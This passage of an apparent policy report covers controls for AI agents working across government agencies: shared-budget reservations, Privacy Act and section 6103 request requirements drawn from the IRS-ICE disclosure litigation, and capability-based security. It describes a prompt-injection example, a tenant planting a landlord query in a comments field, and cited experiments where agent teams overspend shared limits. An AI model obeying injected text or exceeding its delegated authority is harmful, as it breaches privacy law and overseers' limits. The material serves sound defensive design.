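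Sub-agent A then orders $2,000 of computing, B orders $1,900 and C orders $1,800. Each order is well within its token's limit, but together they cost $5,700. The three sub-agents could spend up to $15,000.

Narrowing the tokens' other limits would not prevent overspending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that a narrower token restricts what its holder may do but does not use up any money. Two holders of the same narrow token can both spend the last dollar. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves more generally that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending.

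Showing agents their running total does little to keep them within a shared limit. Heng gave teams of three AI agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. All five ordinary teams exceeded it, using between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the running count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four out of five teams still went over. When software refused the twenty-first command, every team stopped at 20 and made about as much progress on the task. The samples were small and used a single model, but a working block on the twenty-first command would stop any model.

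In an earlier trial, a similar block made no difference because it counted something other than the commands the teams were overusing. The Tax Agency could make the same mistake by limiting only processor hours when the Computing Agency also charges for storage.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a test close to the rent-support example. Three AI agents shared a budget of 60 small units of money, and each had to make a model call that cost 23. Each agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three agents found enough money and together spent 69. Khan then made each agent first reserve an estimated 31 units, under a lock that let only one agent change the balance at a time. Only one agent could then go ahead, and no trial exceeded the budget. The settings made the trials nearly identical, so they show how the failure happens but not how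 often it would occur in practice.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of AI agents overrunning their budgets in open-source projects. The most expensive involved about $2,150. The wider catalogue also includes missing features and requests for them. Eleven of its 110 entries concern agents that start other agents without controlling their combined spending.

### Reserving money before spending it

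The simplest remedy is to divide the budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires that the sub-agents' budgets together stay within the parent's. Three tokens of about $1,667 each could never exceed $5,000. But all three orders in the example would fail, although the budget could pay for any two of them. Khan found the same problem when an equal split left each agent with 20 units, less than the estimated cost of a single call. Fixed shares did keep all five of Heng's teams within the limit. They work better when an agency can predict what each sub-agent will need.

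The alternative is a shared record of the $5,000, in which each sub-agent must reserve an amount before it orders anything. The software checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one indivisible (atomic) step, so two sub-agents cannot claim the same money even if their requests arrive together.

| Event | Available before | Result | Available after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks to reserve $2,000 | $5,000 | Accepted | $3,000 |
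| B asks to reserve $1,900 | $3,000 | Accepted | $1,100 |
| C asks to reserve $1,800 | $1,100 | Refused | $1,100 |
| A's job finishes at a cost of $1,700 | $1,100 | $300 returns to the budget | $1,400 |

C can now order a smaller batch for up to $1,400, or the agent can ask the funds official for another $400. The reservation has to cover the highest possible cost. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check that rejects an oversized request but sets aside no money for an acceptable one.

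Orders that get no reply are harder to handle. Suppose A sends its $2,000 order and gets no reply. After ten minutes, the Tax Agency's software treats the order as failed and returns the $2,000 to the budget, so C's order goes through. But A's order had arrived, and only the reply was lost. The Computing Agency runs all three jobs, and the total is $5,700 again.

Waiting longer does not solve this, because the Tax Agency cannot distinguish a lost order from a delayed reply. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the money stays reserved until the provider proves either that it did the work or that it never accepted the order and no longer can. If no proof arrives, the money may remain unusable and the Tax Agency may miss its deadline. Zhu and Wang checked small models of the protocol exhaustively and ran ten tests on local databases, forcing programs to crash nine times. Spending stayed within the budget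 throughout. When they deliberately allowed refunds after a timeout, the checks detected the expected failure. The ten tests did not use live AI agents or transfer budgets between separate databases.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that combines a shared record with a final check at the point of payment. Its authors are executives of ChainIT, which offers identity and payment services. The protocol turns the transaction's details, including the payer, payee, amount and expiry time, into a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes. It then checks the rules, reserves the money and obtains human approval if the rules require it.

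The protocol issues an execution credential only after these steps. The credential works for one transaction and expires within seconds or minutes. The payment system recalculates the digest from the instruction it received, compares the two digests and uses up the credential. In the paper's example, an agent has $5,000 left for the month and makes two requests for $4,000 at the same time. The record accepts one and refuses the other.

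In the rent-support check, the Computing Agency would make the final comparison. It would accept A's order only with an unused credential for that job and amount, so A could not use the same credential to order again. This works only if the Computing Agency refuses every order without such a credential. If it still accepts an ordinary $5,000 token, a sub-agent can bypass the record.

Blackburn and colleagues do not report implementing or testing the protocol. They acknowledge that existing payment systems do not generally accept such credentials, so each would need an adapter. Heng's and Khan's experiments support enforcing a shared limit before an agent acts, but each ran within a single system and none involved two agencies' accounts.

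Federal budgeting already has a similar step, called a commitment. Officials often set funds aside administratively before they sign the order that creates the legal obligation. An AI agent would have to follow the same sequence, because under the Economy Act a reservation made after the order would come too late. The shared record could also name the appropriation and its expiry date, and software could check both. The funds official would still have to decide whether money for administering taxes may pay for a rent-support check.

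## What a lawful request for personal data must contain

The funds official can decide who pays for the computing, but the income question needs its own legal basis. It concerns 1,200 people who gave their figures to the Tax Agency to pay tax. If we again assume that the three agencies are part of the US federal government, two statutes restrict how the question can be answered. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers most federal records about people, and section 6103 of the tax code sets stricter rules for tax records.

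### The Privacy Act's rule and its exceptions

Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency may not disclose a record about a person to anyone, including another agency, unless that person has requested or agreed to the disclosure in writing. The rule applies to any collection of records that staff search by name or identifying number. It protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

The Act has twelve exceptions, and agencies seeking one another's data mainly use those for "routine uses" and law enforcement. A routine use is a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 30 days before relying on it. Agencies write their own lists of routine uses, so the exception can become very broad. The Third Circuit limited it in *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service*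 (1989) by requiring a real connection between the reason for collecting information and the reason for disclosing it. In that case, Navy investigators had sent a file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service.

To request a record for law enforcement, the head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and specify both the part of the record wanted and the enforcement activity. Checking whether a tenant earned less than $40,000 is not law enforcement, so the Housing Agency would need a routine use. Its AI agent could find the Tax Agency's published list of routine uses and cite one within seconds. But an official at the Tax Agency should already have considered whether verifying eligibility for rent support is compatible with collecting tax.

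### When agencies match records to check a benefit

In 1988, Congress added rules for computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records. The rules apply when agencies match records to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover debts under benefit programmes, and when they compare federal personnel and payroll records. The rent-support check is an eligibility match, so the rules would cover it.

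The two agencies must first sign a written agreement. It has to state the purpose and legal authority of the match, the expected results, each data element they will compare, the approximate number of records, and the start and end dates. It must also explain how they will notify the people concerned, protect the data and destroy it afterwards. Each agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials that includes the agency's inspector general if it has one, has to approve the agreement. The agencies then send it to Congress, and it can take effect no sooner than 30 days later. It lasts for up to 18 months, and the boards may extend it by up to a year if the match has not changed.

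The Housing Agency's agent therefore could not start such a check on its own initiative. It could get an answer within 24 hours only under an agreement already in force.

The Act also bars an agency from cutting, suspending or finally refusing a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them 30 days to object, or the programme's own period if it has one. The agency must verify, where relevant, the amount of the income, whether the person could use it, and when they had it. A board may waive verification only for reliable data about benefits that the other agency paid.

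This complicates the yes-or-no design of the rent-support check. The Housing Agency must establish an applicant's income before refusing support, but a "no" from the Tax Agency doesn't include the amount. The caseworker would have to ask the applicant for pay slips or a tax statement. This extra step seems acceptable because it affects only applicants who get a "no", and the Tax Agency doesn't disclose anyone's exact income.

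### What section 6103 demands

Congress rewrote section 6103 in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use tax records to harass people on its "enemies list". Tax returns and related data are now confidential unless an exception applies. *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), a D.C. Circuit opinion, sets out section 6103(i)(2), the exception for investigations of crimes unrelated to tax.

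The head or inspector general of the investigating agency must make the request in writing. It must include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the statute under which the agency is investigating, and the specific reason why the data may be relevant. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may disclose the data only to officers and employees "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or a related proceeding, and only for their use in that investigation or proceeding. If a request meets all the conditions, the IRS must answer.

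This exception does not cover what taxpayers file, apart from their names, addresses and taxpayer numbers. The Housing Agency could not use it for the rent-support check, because the agency is not investigating a crime and the income on a tenant's return comes from the tenant. The agency would instead rely on section 6103(l)(7), which permits disclosure of some income data for listed benefit programmes, including certain federal housing assistance, as far as an agency needs the data to determine eligibility or the correct amount of benefit. A tenant could also consent to disclosure. Still, the criminal exception is the better guide to what a request should contain, because judges have recently tested each item it requires.

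### How the IRS gave 47,289 addresses to ICE

The test arose from requests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. In February 2025, ICE asked the IRS for data on about 700,000 people with standing deportation orders, including their addresses, Social Security numbers and relatives. The IRS refused because the request did not meet the legal requirements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

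On April 7, 2025, the IRS and ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, signed an agreement on how ICE would make such requests. For each person, ICE would supply all the information the statute requires, the date and case number of the removal order, and the identities of the ICE staff personally engaged in the investigation. The IRS would review each request and return any that were incomplete or invalid.

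ICE's first request under the agreement, in mid-June, covered its "full alien population" of more than seven million people. An ICE official told the IRS that the primary goal was to enrich ICE's own data. The IRS refused again. The request had not come from the head of ICE, gave no specific reasons, did not adequately identify the staff who would receive the data, and contained no promise to use it only for criminal investigations.

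ICE tried again on June 27, this time for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. It cited a law that makes it a crime to stay in the country more than 90 days after a final removal order. It also named a single employee as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million cases. The IRS official who had overseen the previous refusal told staff to send nothing until he approved. Treasury officials had the staff ask a different IRS official, who gave legal approval the same day. On August 7, the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses, about 3.7% of the number requested.

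The IRS released most of those addresses without comparing the address ICE had supplied with its own records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), if an entry in ICE's file included a Social Security number, software compared the first name, last name and number with the tax records and released the last known address when all three matched. ICE's address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number, in place of a zip code. The appeal judges later pointed out that any random digits of the right length would pass (quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*).

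This procedure produced 42,695 of the disclosures, or 90.3%. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. The IRS compared addresses only when ICE had supplied no taxpayer number.

This was conventional automated matching and involved no AI agents. The law and the agreement both required an address, but the software only checked for digits. A clerk might skip the address on one file, but a matching rule that omits it repeats the mistake on every file it processes, and each result looks valid.

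A small manual check would probably have exposed the problem, though reading the matching rule would have been quicker. The IRS later estimated that fewer than 5% of the 47,289 disclosures relied on visibly incomplete or insufficient addresses. If the true share was 4%, an official who read 100 entries chosen at random would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one such address (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰).

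Automation was only part of the cause. People chose to name one employee for 1.28 million cases, and a person gave the legal approval. About a week before the disclosure, the IRS's chief privacy officer wrote that it was unclear whether the agency's commissioner had been briefed. Another human signature would not have helped much if officials could again choose who signed.

### Why the court stopped the disclosures

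A small-business association, two unions and the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which gives tax advice to people on low incomes, challenged the data sharing. On November 21, 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the IRS's policy and barred further disclosures to ICE under the criminal exception unless they strictly complied with the statute.

She found four likely violations. The IRS had not confirmed that ICE supplied an address belonging to each taxpayer. ICE had not stated a tax period, although somebody had limited the search to January 2022 onwards. Its reason for wanting the addresses was circular, amounting to a claim that they might matter to the investigation because ICE was investigating. Finally, one employee could not be personally and directly engaged in 47,000 criminal matters, let alone 1.28 million.

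The government answered that an investigation can start with a high-level view of the data. It said one person could compare 47,000 removal dates with today's date and see who had stayed more than 90 days. Kollar-Kotelly replied that ICE already had those dates and needed no tax records for that calculation. In her reading, the recipient must work on the substance of the case, not merely pass the data to colleagues.

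The government's fallback argument, which matters more for AI agents, was that the agreement made ICE responsible for naming the right staff and that the IRS could reasonably rely on ICE's word. The judge rejected this because Congress had given the IRS the duty to apply section 6103. An agency that provides data therefore can't satisfy the statute just by recording the requester's claim to meet its requirements, at least when the claim is as implausible as this one.

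Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that software could confirm that a request states a tax period, and could retrieve the data once the other conditions were met. But she held that deciding whether a reason is "specific" requires human judgement. The IRS had made that decision wrongly in this case, apparently without using automation.

### Why another panel let the agreement stand

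In a separate case, immigrant organisations had challenged the April agreement. They argued that the statute did not allow ICE to request addresses alone, and such requests had been invalid under the IRS's own manual. On February 24, 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled against them. Judge Edwards reasoned that the statute expressly excludes a taxpayer's identity, including the address, from the data it protects most strongly. An agency that supplies a name and an address can therefore ask for the last known address. The panel also regarded the agreement as a non-binding policy statement, which courts cannot review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

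The ruling covered only the agreement's text, which did require the statutory fields. The judges expressly gave no opinion on what the agencies had done after signing it. The procedure in the other case had departed from that text. The government relied on the February ruling when it appealed Kollar-Kotelly's order. At the hearing, Judge Patricia Millett, who sat on both panels, called the IRS's sworn account of the procedure "exhibit A", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

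The IRS had filed that account on February 11, admitting that some disclosures rested on incomplete addresses. On February 26, Kollar-Kotelly found that it confirmed about 42,695 violations, one for each address released on the basis of a name and taxpayer number alone (Farrell, 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). The count is much higher than the IRS's estimate of under 5%, or fewer than 2,400 people, because the judge counted every address the IRS had failed to check. Many of the addresses ICE supplied may have been valid, and most of the disclosures probably concerned the right person, since the name and taxpayer number matched, but Congress had required the address as well.

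The government also argued on appeal that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that allowed them to sue and that there was no final agency action to review, Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error* reports. According to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*, it attributed the flawed disclosures to an "inadvertent misapplication" of a lawful policy and complained that the injunction created a "pre-clearance regime". The error may have been unintended, but it is hard to accept that it was a misapplication, because the matching rule would have produced the same result on the next file.

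On September 8, 2026, a second D.C. Circuit panel unanimously upheld the injunction, as Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the panel found the procedure likely unlawful because it did not require ICE to submit any address for the taxpayer or limit disclosure to people directly engaged in the investigation. The judges treated the procedure as final agency action because it departed from the agreement's requirements. They did not need to decide whether a human must review each stated reason, so that point still rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

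The panel also upheld a duty to notify the court before further disclosures. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the judges thought unlawful disclosures would be difficult or impossible to remedy afterwards, and warned of civil and criminal consequences for wilful ones. They replied to the complaint that the order hampered criminal investigations by saying the government had no legitimate interest in investigating in violation of the statute.

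Blocking the IRS did not stop ICE from using the addresses it already had, because ICE was not a party to that case. On February 5, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts hearing a separate lawsuit barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing, using or distributing the data. The First Circuit, the appeals court for that region, heard the government's appeal on October 7. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No decision had been publicly reported by early December. The rulings so far are preliminary, and the district court has not yet reached a final judgment in the Center for Taxpayer Rights case.

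The Privacy Act's matching rules would probably not have prevented the disclosures. The match appears to fall outside those rules because the IRS was not checking benefits, recovering programme debts or comparing payrolls, so no Data Integrity Board had to approve it. Many people in ICE's file would also have lacked the Act's protection because they were neither citizens nor permanent residents, although Section 6103 protects taxpayers regardless of nationality.

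### From the statute to request fields

An agency could turn the conditions in section 6103(i)(2) into fields that every request from an AI agent must contain. The table lists these fields for the rent-support check, with the housing purpose in place of the criminal investigation. The last row comes from the Privacy Act.

| Field | What software can verify | What needs judgement | What the rent-support request would state |
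|---|---|---|---|
| Person making the request | The signature belongs to an authorised official | Whether the official considered this kind of request | The requesting official's name, office and signature |
| Name and address | Both match the same tax file | Whether a near-match is the same person | Each applicant's name, address and taxpayer number |
| Tax period | The request gives one, and the search stays within it | Whether that period is needed | 2025 |
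| Legal authority | The cited provision is on an approved list | Whether the provision covers this use | The housing rule on income and the tax-law exception that permits an answer |
| Specific reason | The field is filled in and the case number exists | Whether the reason explains the need for this person's data | The applicant's case number, and the rule that 2025 income must be below $40,000 |
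| Recipients | Each is a current employee; the number of cases per person | Whether each person really works on the cases | The caseworker who is deciding the applications |
| Permitted use | The request contains the required undertaking | Whether the planned use fits it | Only to decide these rent-support applications |
| Matching agreement | Its dates, parties and data elements cover the request | Whether its safeguards are adequate | The agreement's number and expiry date |

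The statute has no field for the form of the answer, so the Tax Agency would need to add one. For the rent-support check, the field would allow only one yes-or-no answer per person, given within 24 hours.

Software should compare each field with a record that the requester does not control. The IRS's check failed because it tested only the format of what ICE typed. Suppose 40 of the 1,200 applicants have no street address on file. If the Tax Agency's software accepts any five digits, the Housing Agency's agent can fill in those entries with a postal code or an invented number and get all 1,200 answers. Software that compares each address with the tax file can answer the entries that match and send the 40 back to the caseworker.

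ICE's reason was visibly circular, but an AI agent could fill the field for reasons with 1,200 individual, plausible explanations in a few minutes. A case number that the Tax Agency can check against the Housing Agency's register is better evidence that a tenant applied than a plausible explanation is. The releasing official would still have to judge whether the eligibility rule justifies the question. The official could do this once for the whole batch, because the same rule applies to every applicant. However, a court that followed Kollar-Kotelly closely might want some review of individual cases.

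Counting the cases for which a request names the same person would have caught the problem with ICE's recipient. Software could refer to an official any request that names one person for more than, say, 2,000 cases. The rent-support check would pass with one caseworker named for 1,200 applications, provided the caseworker actually decides them.

The Housing Agency should not name its AI agent as the recipient. Section 6103(i)(2) permits disclosure to officers and employees, and an AI agent is neither. An agent that collects the answers and gives them to whichever official asks would also resemble the intermediary whom Kollar-Kotelly excluded. It is safer to address the answers to the caseworker and let the agent handle them only for that caseworker's decisions. If a colleague takes over the applications, the Housing Agency should send an amended request naming the colleague before its agent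 passes on any answers.

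## How capability-based security keeps a request within its authority

A complete request to the Tax Agency states what the Housing Agency wants and why, but it doesn't limit what the Tax Agency's AI agent can do. That agent can read every tax file, because the next request could concern anyone. Computer scientists have long studied programs that have broad rights but work for people with narrower ones. They disagree about whether a system should list the permitted users of each resource or give each program only the rights it needs for the job.

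### Access lists and capabilities

A capability is held by a user or program, and it both names a resource and gives the right to use it. An access list is instead attached to the resource and records who may use it and how. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that ran several programs at once and had to keep them from interfering with one another.

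Both methods can record the same rights. At the Tax Agency, these might be:

| Person or program | Tax files | Record of requests | Computing account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax Agency's agent | Read | Add entries | Place orders |
| Releasing official | Read | Read | None |
| Funds official | None | Read | Set the limit |

In a table of access rights, each column is the access list for one resource, and each row is one holder's set of capabilities. Many computer scientists have concluded that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) disagreed in *Capability Myths Demolished*, because the table shows who has which rights at one moment but not how those rights change or how a program refers to a resource.

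Under an access list, a program asks for a resource by name, and the system separately looks up the right to use it. Anyone can write down a taxpayer number, including people who aren't allowed to see the file. A program that uses capabilities can name a resource only by presenting the right to use it.

Access lists also need an up-to-date register of everyone who might appear on them. Such a register works for officials, but it is hard to keep current when AI agents can start and stop sub-agents within minutes. In practice, access lists therefore name user accounts, and every program running under an account gets all of that account's rights. The three sub-agents that overspent the computing budget would probably have shared one entry.

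### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example of what can go wrong comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The company's engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held Tymshare's billing file. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one entered the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

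The customer was allowed to name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in its directory. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the directory permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. He called such a program a confused deputy.

The simple repairs did not work. If the compiler refused to write to any file in that directory, it would turn away customers who were entitled to write there. If it refused only the billing file, the other sensitive files would stay exposed, and engineers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added a new one. Tymshare gave programs a command for choosing between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. At one point, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

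### The same fault at the Tax Agency

Suppose the Housing Agency's agent notices that one applicant pays an unusually high rent and asks the Tax Agency's agent whether the applicant's landlord declared it as income. Checking landlords' taxes is not part of the Housing Agency's mandate. But the Tax Agency's agent sends the landlord's taxpayer number to the file server, which finds that agent on its access list and returns the file. The Tax Agency's agent then tells the Housing Agency's agent that the landlord did not declare the rent.

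The signatures are valid and the server has applied its access list correctly. Yet the Housing Agency has obtained information it had no right to request, because the server checked the rights of the Tax Agency's agent and nobody checked the Housing Agency's.

AI agents are easier to mislead than a compiler, since instructions and data both reach them as text. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, classify this as a variant of the confused deputy problem. For example, a tenant in a dispute could write "also confirm what my landlord declared" in the comments field of an application, and the Housing Agency's agent might pass the request on. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to call a tool should count only as a proposal, which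 other software authorises or refuses.

### Joining the name to the right

In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives the compiler another for the output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it. The compiler uses each capability for its intended purpose and needs no file names or extra checks. Hardy reports that systems built this way were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, though he worked for a company that developed a capability system.

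At the Tax Agency, this would mean that the file server no longer accepts a taxpayer number alone. After the releasing official approves the list of applicants, conventional software would create 1,200 capabilities, each for one applicant's 2025 income record, and give them to the agent for this job. The agent might still have the landlord's taxpayer number, but it would have no capability for the landlord's file. A request for that file would fail even if a hidden instruction had led the agent to make it.

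This protection fails if the agent also keeps its general right to read tax files. Miller and colleagues compare capabilities to keys and warn that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every key it has until one opens the door. An AI agent runs the same risk if it responds to a refusal by trying another credential.

The agent can pass on only part of its authority when it delegates work. If it divides the applicants equally among three sub-agents, each needs only 400 of the 1,200 capabilities. If someone then misleads one sub-agent, it can expose at most 400 records.

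A capability can refer to a running program as well as to a stored file, so the agency can also wrap a right inside a small program. In this case, only the program can read the income records, and it answers just "yes" or "no" when asked whether an applicant's 2025 income was below $40,000. The agent gets a capability to call the program but none for the records. The program fixes the threshold and answers only once per person.

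To be able to withdraw access later, the Tax Agency adds a forwarder, a program that passes messages on to the answering program. It gives the Housing Agency a capability for the forwarder and keeps the switch that turns the forwarder off. Once the forwarder is off, the Housing Agency still has its capability but can no longer use it to get data. Any copies of the capability stop working too, because they also refer to the forwarder. Miller and colleagues trace this design to a 1974 thesis by David Redell.

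### Copies, withdrawal and knowing who has access

Critics of capabilities have long argued that owners lose control of them because anyone who receives a capability can pass it on. In 1984, W. E. Boebert illustrated this with two programs, one cleared for secret files and one not. The uncleared program has a capability to write to an ordinary file, and it stores that capability in the file. The cleared program, which may read ordinary files, finds the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into the file.

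Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems store the two separately, and a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. If no such connection links two groups of programs, no capability can move between them. KeyKOS, the operating system that Hardy's company developed, confined programs this way.

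The critics' other main claim was that nobody can take a capability back once it has been given away. This is literally true, but switching off a forwarder makes the capability useless, which is normally what the owner wants. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* says that earlier "proofs" that capability systems could not revoke or confine access assumed that a system controls access only by rearranging who holds which rights. When a forwarder is switched off, the Housing Agency still holds its capability but can no longer use it.

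On a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter praised the 2003 paper but wrote that it "cheats a bit" by extending the capability model to answer complaints about it. Frantz (2015) quoted the criticism in a reply headed *Capability Myths Demolished* and conceded that the paper had "an overtone of annoyance".

Leichter's complaint matters more between agencies than within one. Miller and colleagues' answer on copying works only if the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from data. They accept the objection for capabilities that work like copyable keys, such as signed certificates that a holder can give to anyone. Two agencies in separate trust domains have no common operating system, so whatever one sends the other is data that the recipient can copy. The Tax Agency can confine capabilities on its own machines but not on the Housing Agency's. It can still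 withdraw access as long as the forwarder runs on its own servers.

Access lists also make auditing easier, an advantage the 2003 paper does not directly address. An auditor can read the list to see who may open a tax file, whereas finding every holder of a capability could mean searching for copies across several agencies. The paper does note that access lists usually identify accounts rather than individual programs, so the auditor might find only an entry for "Tax Agency's agent". Giving each recipient a separate forwarder would let the Tax Agency list the recipients it chose and record every call, but the agency still would not know who else had a copy. For a public body that must account for access to tax records, this is probably the most serious of the three objections. The agency can reduce the problem by keeping an access list of approved recipients and using it to issue capabilities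 that expire within hours.

### Working out who is speaking for whom

A capability shows what its holder may do, but not on whose behalf the holder is acting. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic for this. Its central relation is "speaks for". If A speaks for B, the system treats any statement A makes as if B had made it too.

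Let K be the signing key of the Housing Agency's requesting official, Q the official, and r the request to answer the income question for the 1,200 applicants. The Tax Agency reasons as follows:

- K speaks for Q, according to a certificate from an issuer that the Tax Agency trusts.
- K says r, because the signature on the message is valid.
- Therefore, Q says r.

This establishes who made the request. To act on it, the Tax Agency would also have to accept that Q controls r, which in this logic means that if Q says r, the server carries it out. The Tax Agency should not accept this, because Q works for the Housing Agency and has no power to release tax data.

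The logic also distinguishes quoting someone from acting for them. If the Housing Agency's agent uses its own key to sign a message saying that Q asks for r, the agent is only quoting Q. It acts for Q only if Q has delegated authority to it, normally by signing a certificate. The line "approved by the requesting official" in an agent's message is therefore a quotation until the agent supplies that certificate. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, describes a system that puts the theory into practice.

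### Why a request between agencies has two sources of authority

Recent work on AI agents generally assumes that authority starts with one person. Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority and require every later action to stay within what that user delegated. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires each delegation in a chain to be narrower than the one before. The assumption of a single source suits an assistant that reads its user's email, because the user could have read the email personally.

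Capability-based security does not suit the rent-support check. No one at the Housing Agency, including the caseworker, can open tax files, which is why the agency is asking. If the Tax Agency's agent could use only the authority it received from the caseworker, it would have to refuse every request. If it used all of its own authority instead, it would be a confused deputy and would answer the question about the landlord.

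Abadi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In one of their examples, a file server lets a trusted computer read a program file that the computer's user may run but not read. The server relies on the computer to run the program without showing the user the file's contents. Similarly, the Tax Agency's agent may use an income record to give the Housing Agency a "yes" or "no", but the Housing Agency may not see the record.

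A request from one agency to another depends on the authority of both. Its purpose must come from the requesting agency's own mandate, and the access it uses must come from the providing agency's own legal powers. German law on official assistance divides legal responsibility in much the same way.

The Tax Agency could give the Housing Agency a capability for the yes-or-no program in advance. This is a good way to provide access, but the grant can't be the only root of authority, because the capability would work just as well if a Housing Agency employee used it to check a neighbour's income. The Tax Agency granted it for rent-support decisions, and only the Housing Agency's mandate and case records can show that a particular question serves such a decision.

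### The intersection rule

The legal and technical requirements can be combined into one rule. It is a synthesis; neither the statutes nor the security papers state it in this form. For a purpose *p*, the providing agency's agent may act only within the overlap of three sets:

**Permitted(*p*) = Ask(*p*) ∩ Provide(*p*) ∩ Approved(*p*)**

Ask(*p*) contains everything the requesting agency may lawfully request for that purpose. Provide(*p*) contains everything the providing agency may lawfully do for the same purpose. Approved(*p*) contains what the responsible officials at both agencies have approved, individually or through a standing approval. The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets.

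The purpose matters most in Provide(*p*). The Tax Agency may read the landlord's file to collect tax, but not for a rent-support decision. An ordinary access list records that the agent may read the file but not for what purpose, so it lacks the information needed to stop the answer.

Suppose the agencies' matching agreement covers only yes-or-no answers about the 1,200 applicants. The rule then gives these results:

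| Question from the Housing Agency's agent | May the Housing Agency ask? | May the Tax Agency answer for this purpose? | Have the officials approved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this applicant's 2025 income below $40,000? | Yes, to decide eligibility | Yes, under the tax-law exception and the agreement | Yes | Answer |
| Did this applicant's landlord declare the rent? | No, this is outside its mandate | No, it may use the file only for tax purposes | No | Refuse |
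| What was this applicant's exact 2025 income? | Yes, housing law lets it establish income | No, the agreement covers only yes or no | Yes, both approved "income data" in general terms | Refuse |

Approval is a separate condition because, as with the exact-income question, the releasing official cannot give the Tax Agency a power that the law or the agreement withholds. The courts blocked further IRS disclosures to ICE even though an official had approved the first release.

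The logic of Abadi and colleagues can express the approval condition as a joint signature. Two officials jointly say a statement r if each says r, and a server can be set to act only on their joint statement. The requesting official could sign in March and the releasing official in June, but both must have approved the same thing. If one approved "income checks for rent support" and the other approved "answers to the Housing Agency", neither has specifically approved the 1,200 questions, so someone must decide whether both approvals cover them.

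Ibrahim and Li's design comes close to the intersection rule in one respect, because it adds limits on delegation to an organisation's existing access rules and permits an action only if both allow it. An agency could use it to enforce its own part of the rule. However, agents in the design still inherit their authority from a user, so it would need a separate way to represent the requesting agency's purpose.

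The Housing Agency gave the Tax Agency no power to spend money, so a strict rule that authority can only narrow along a delegation chain would wrongly block the Tax Agency's $5,000 computing order. Under the intersection rule, the Computing Agency checks the order as a new request. It needs to know whether the Tax Agency may buy computing for this purpose, whether the Computing Agency may supply it, and whether the Tax Agency's funds official has approved the $5,000. The powers for this step come from those two agencies, but the limits of the Housing Agency's original request still apply to the job.

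Software can calculate the overlap only if somebody has written down each set precisely enough. The Tax Agency can write down its own powers and its officials' approvals, but it relies on evidence sent with the request for the Housing Agency's purpose and the requesting official's approval.

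## How a credential can carry limits that the next agency can check

A token can carry evidence of the Housing Agency's purpose and the requesting official's approval, along with the limits of the request. Several AI agents will handle the request, and each should pass on no more authority than the next one needs. At each hand-over, an agent can get a new, narrower token from a server or narrow the token it already has on its own.

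### Getting each token from a server

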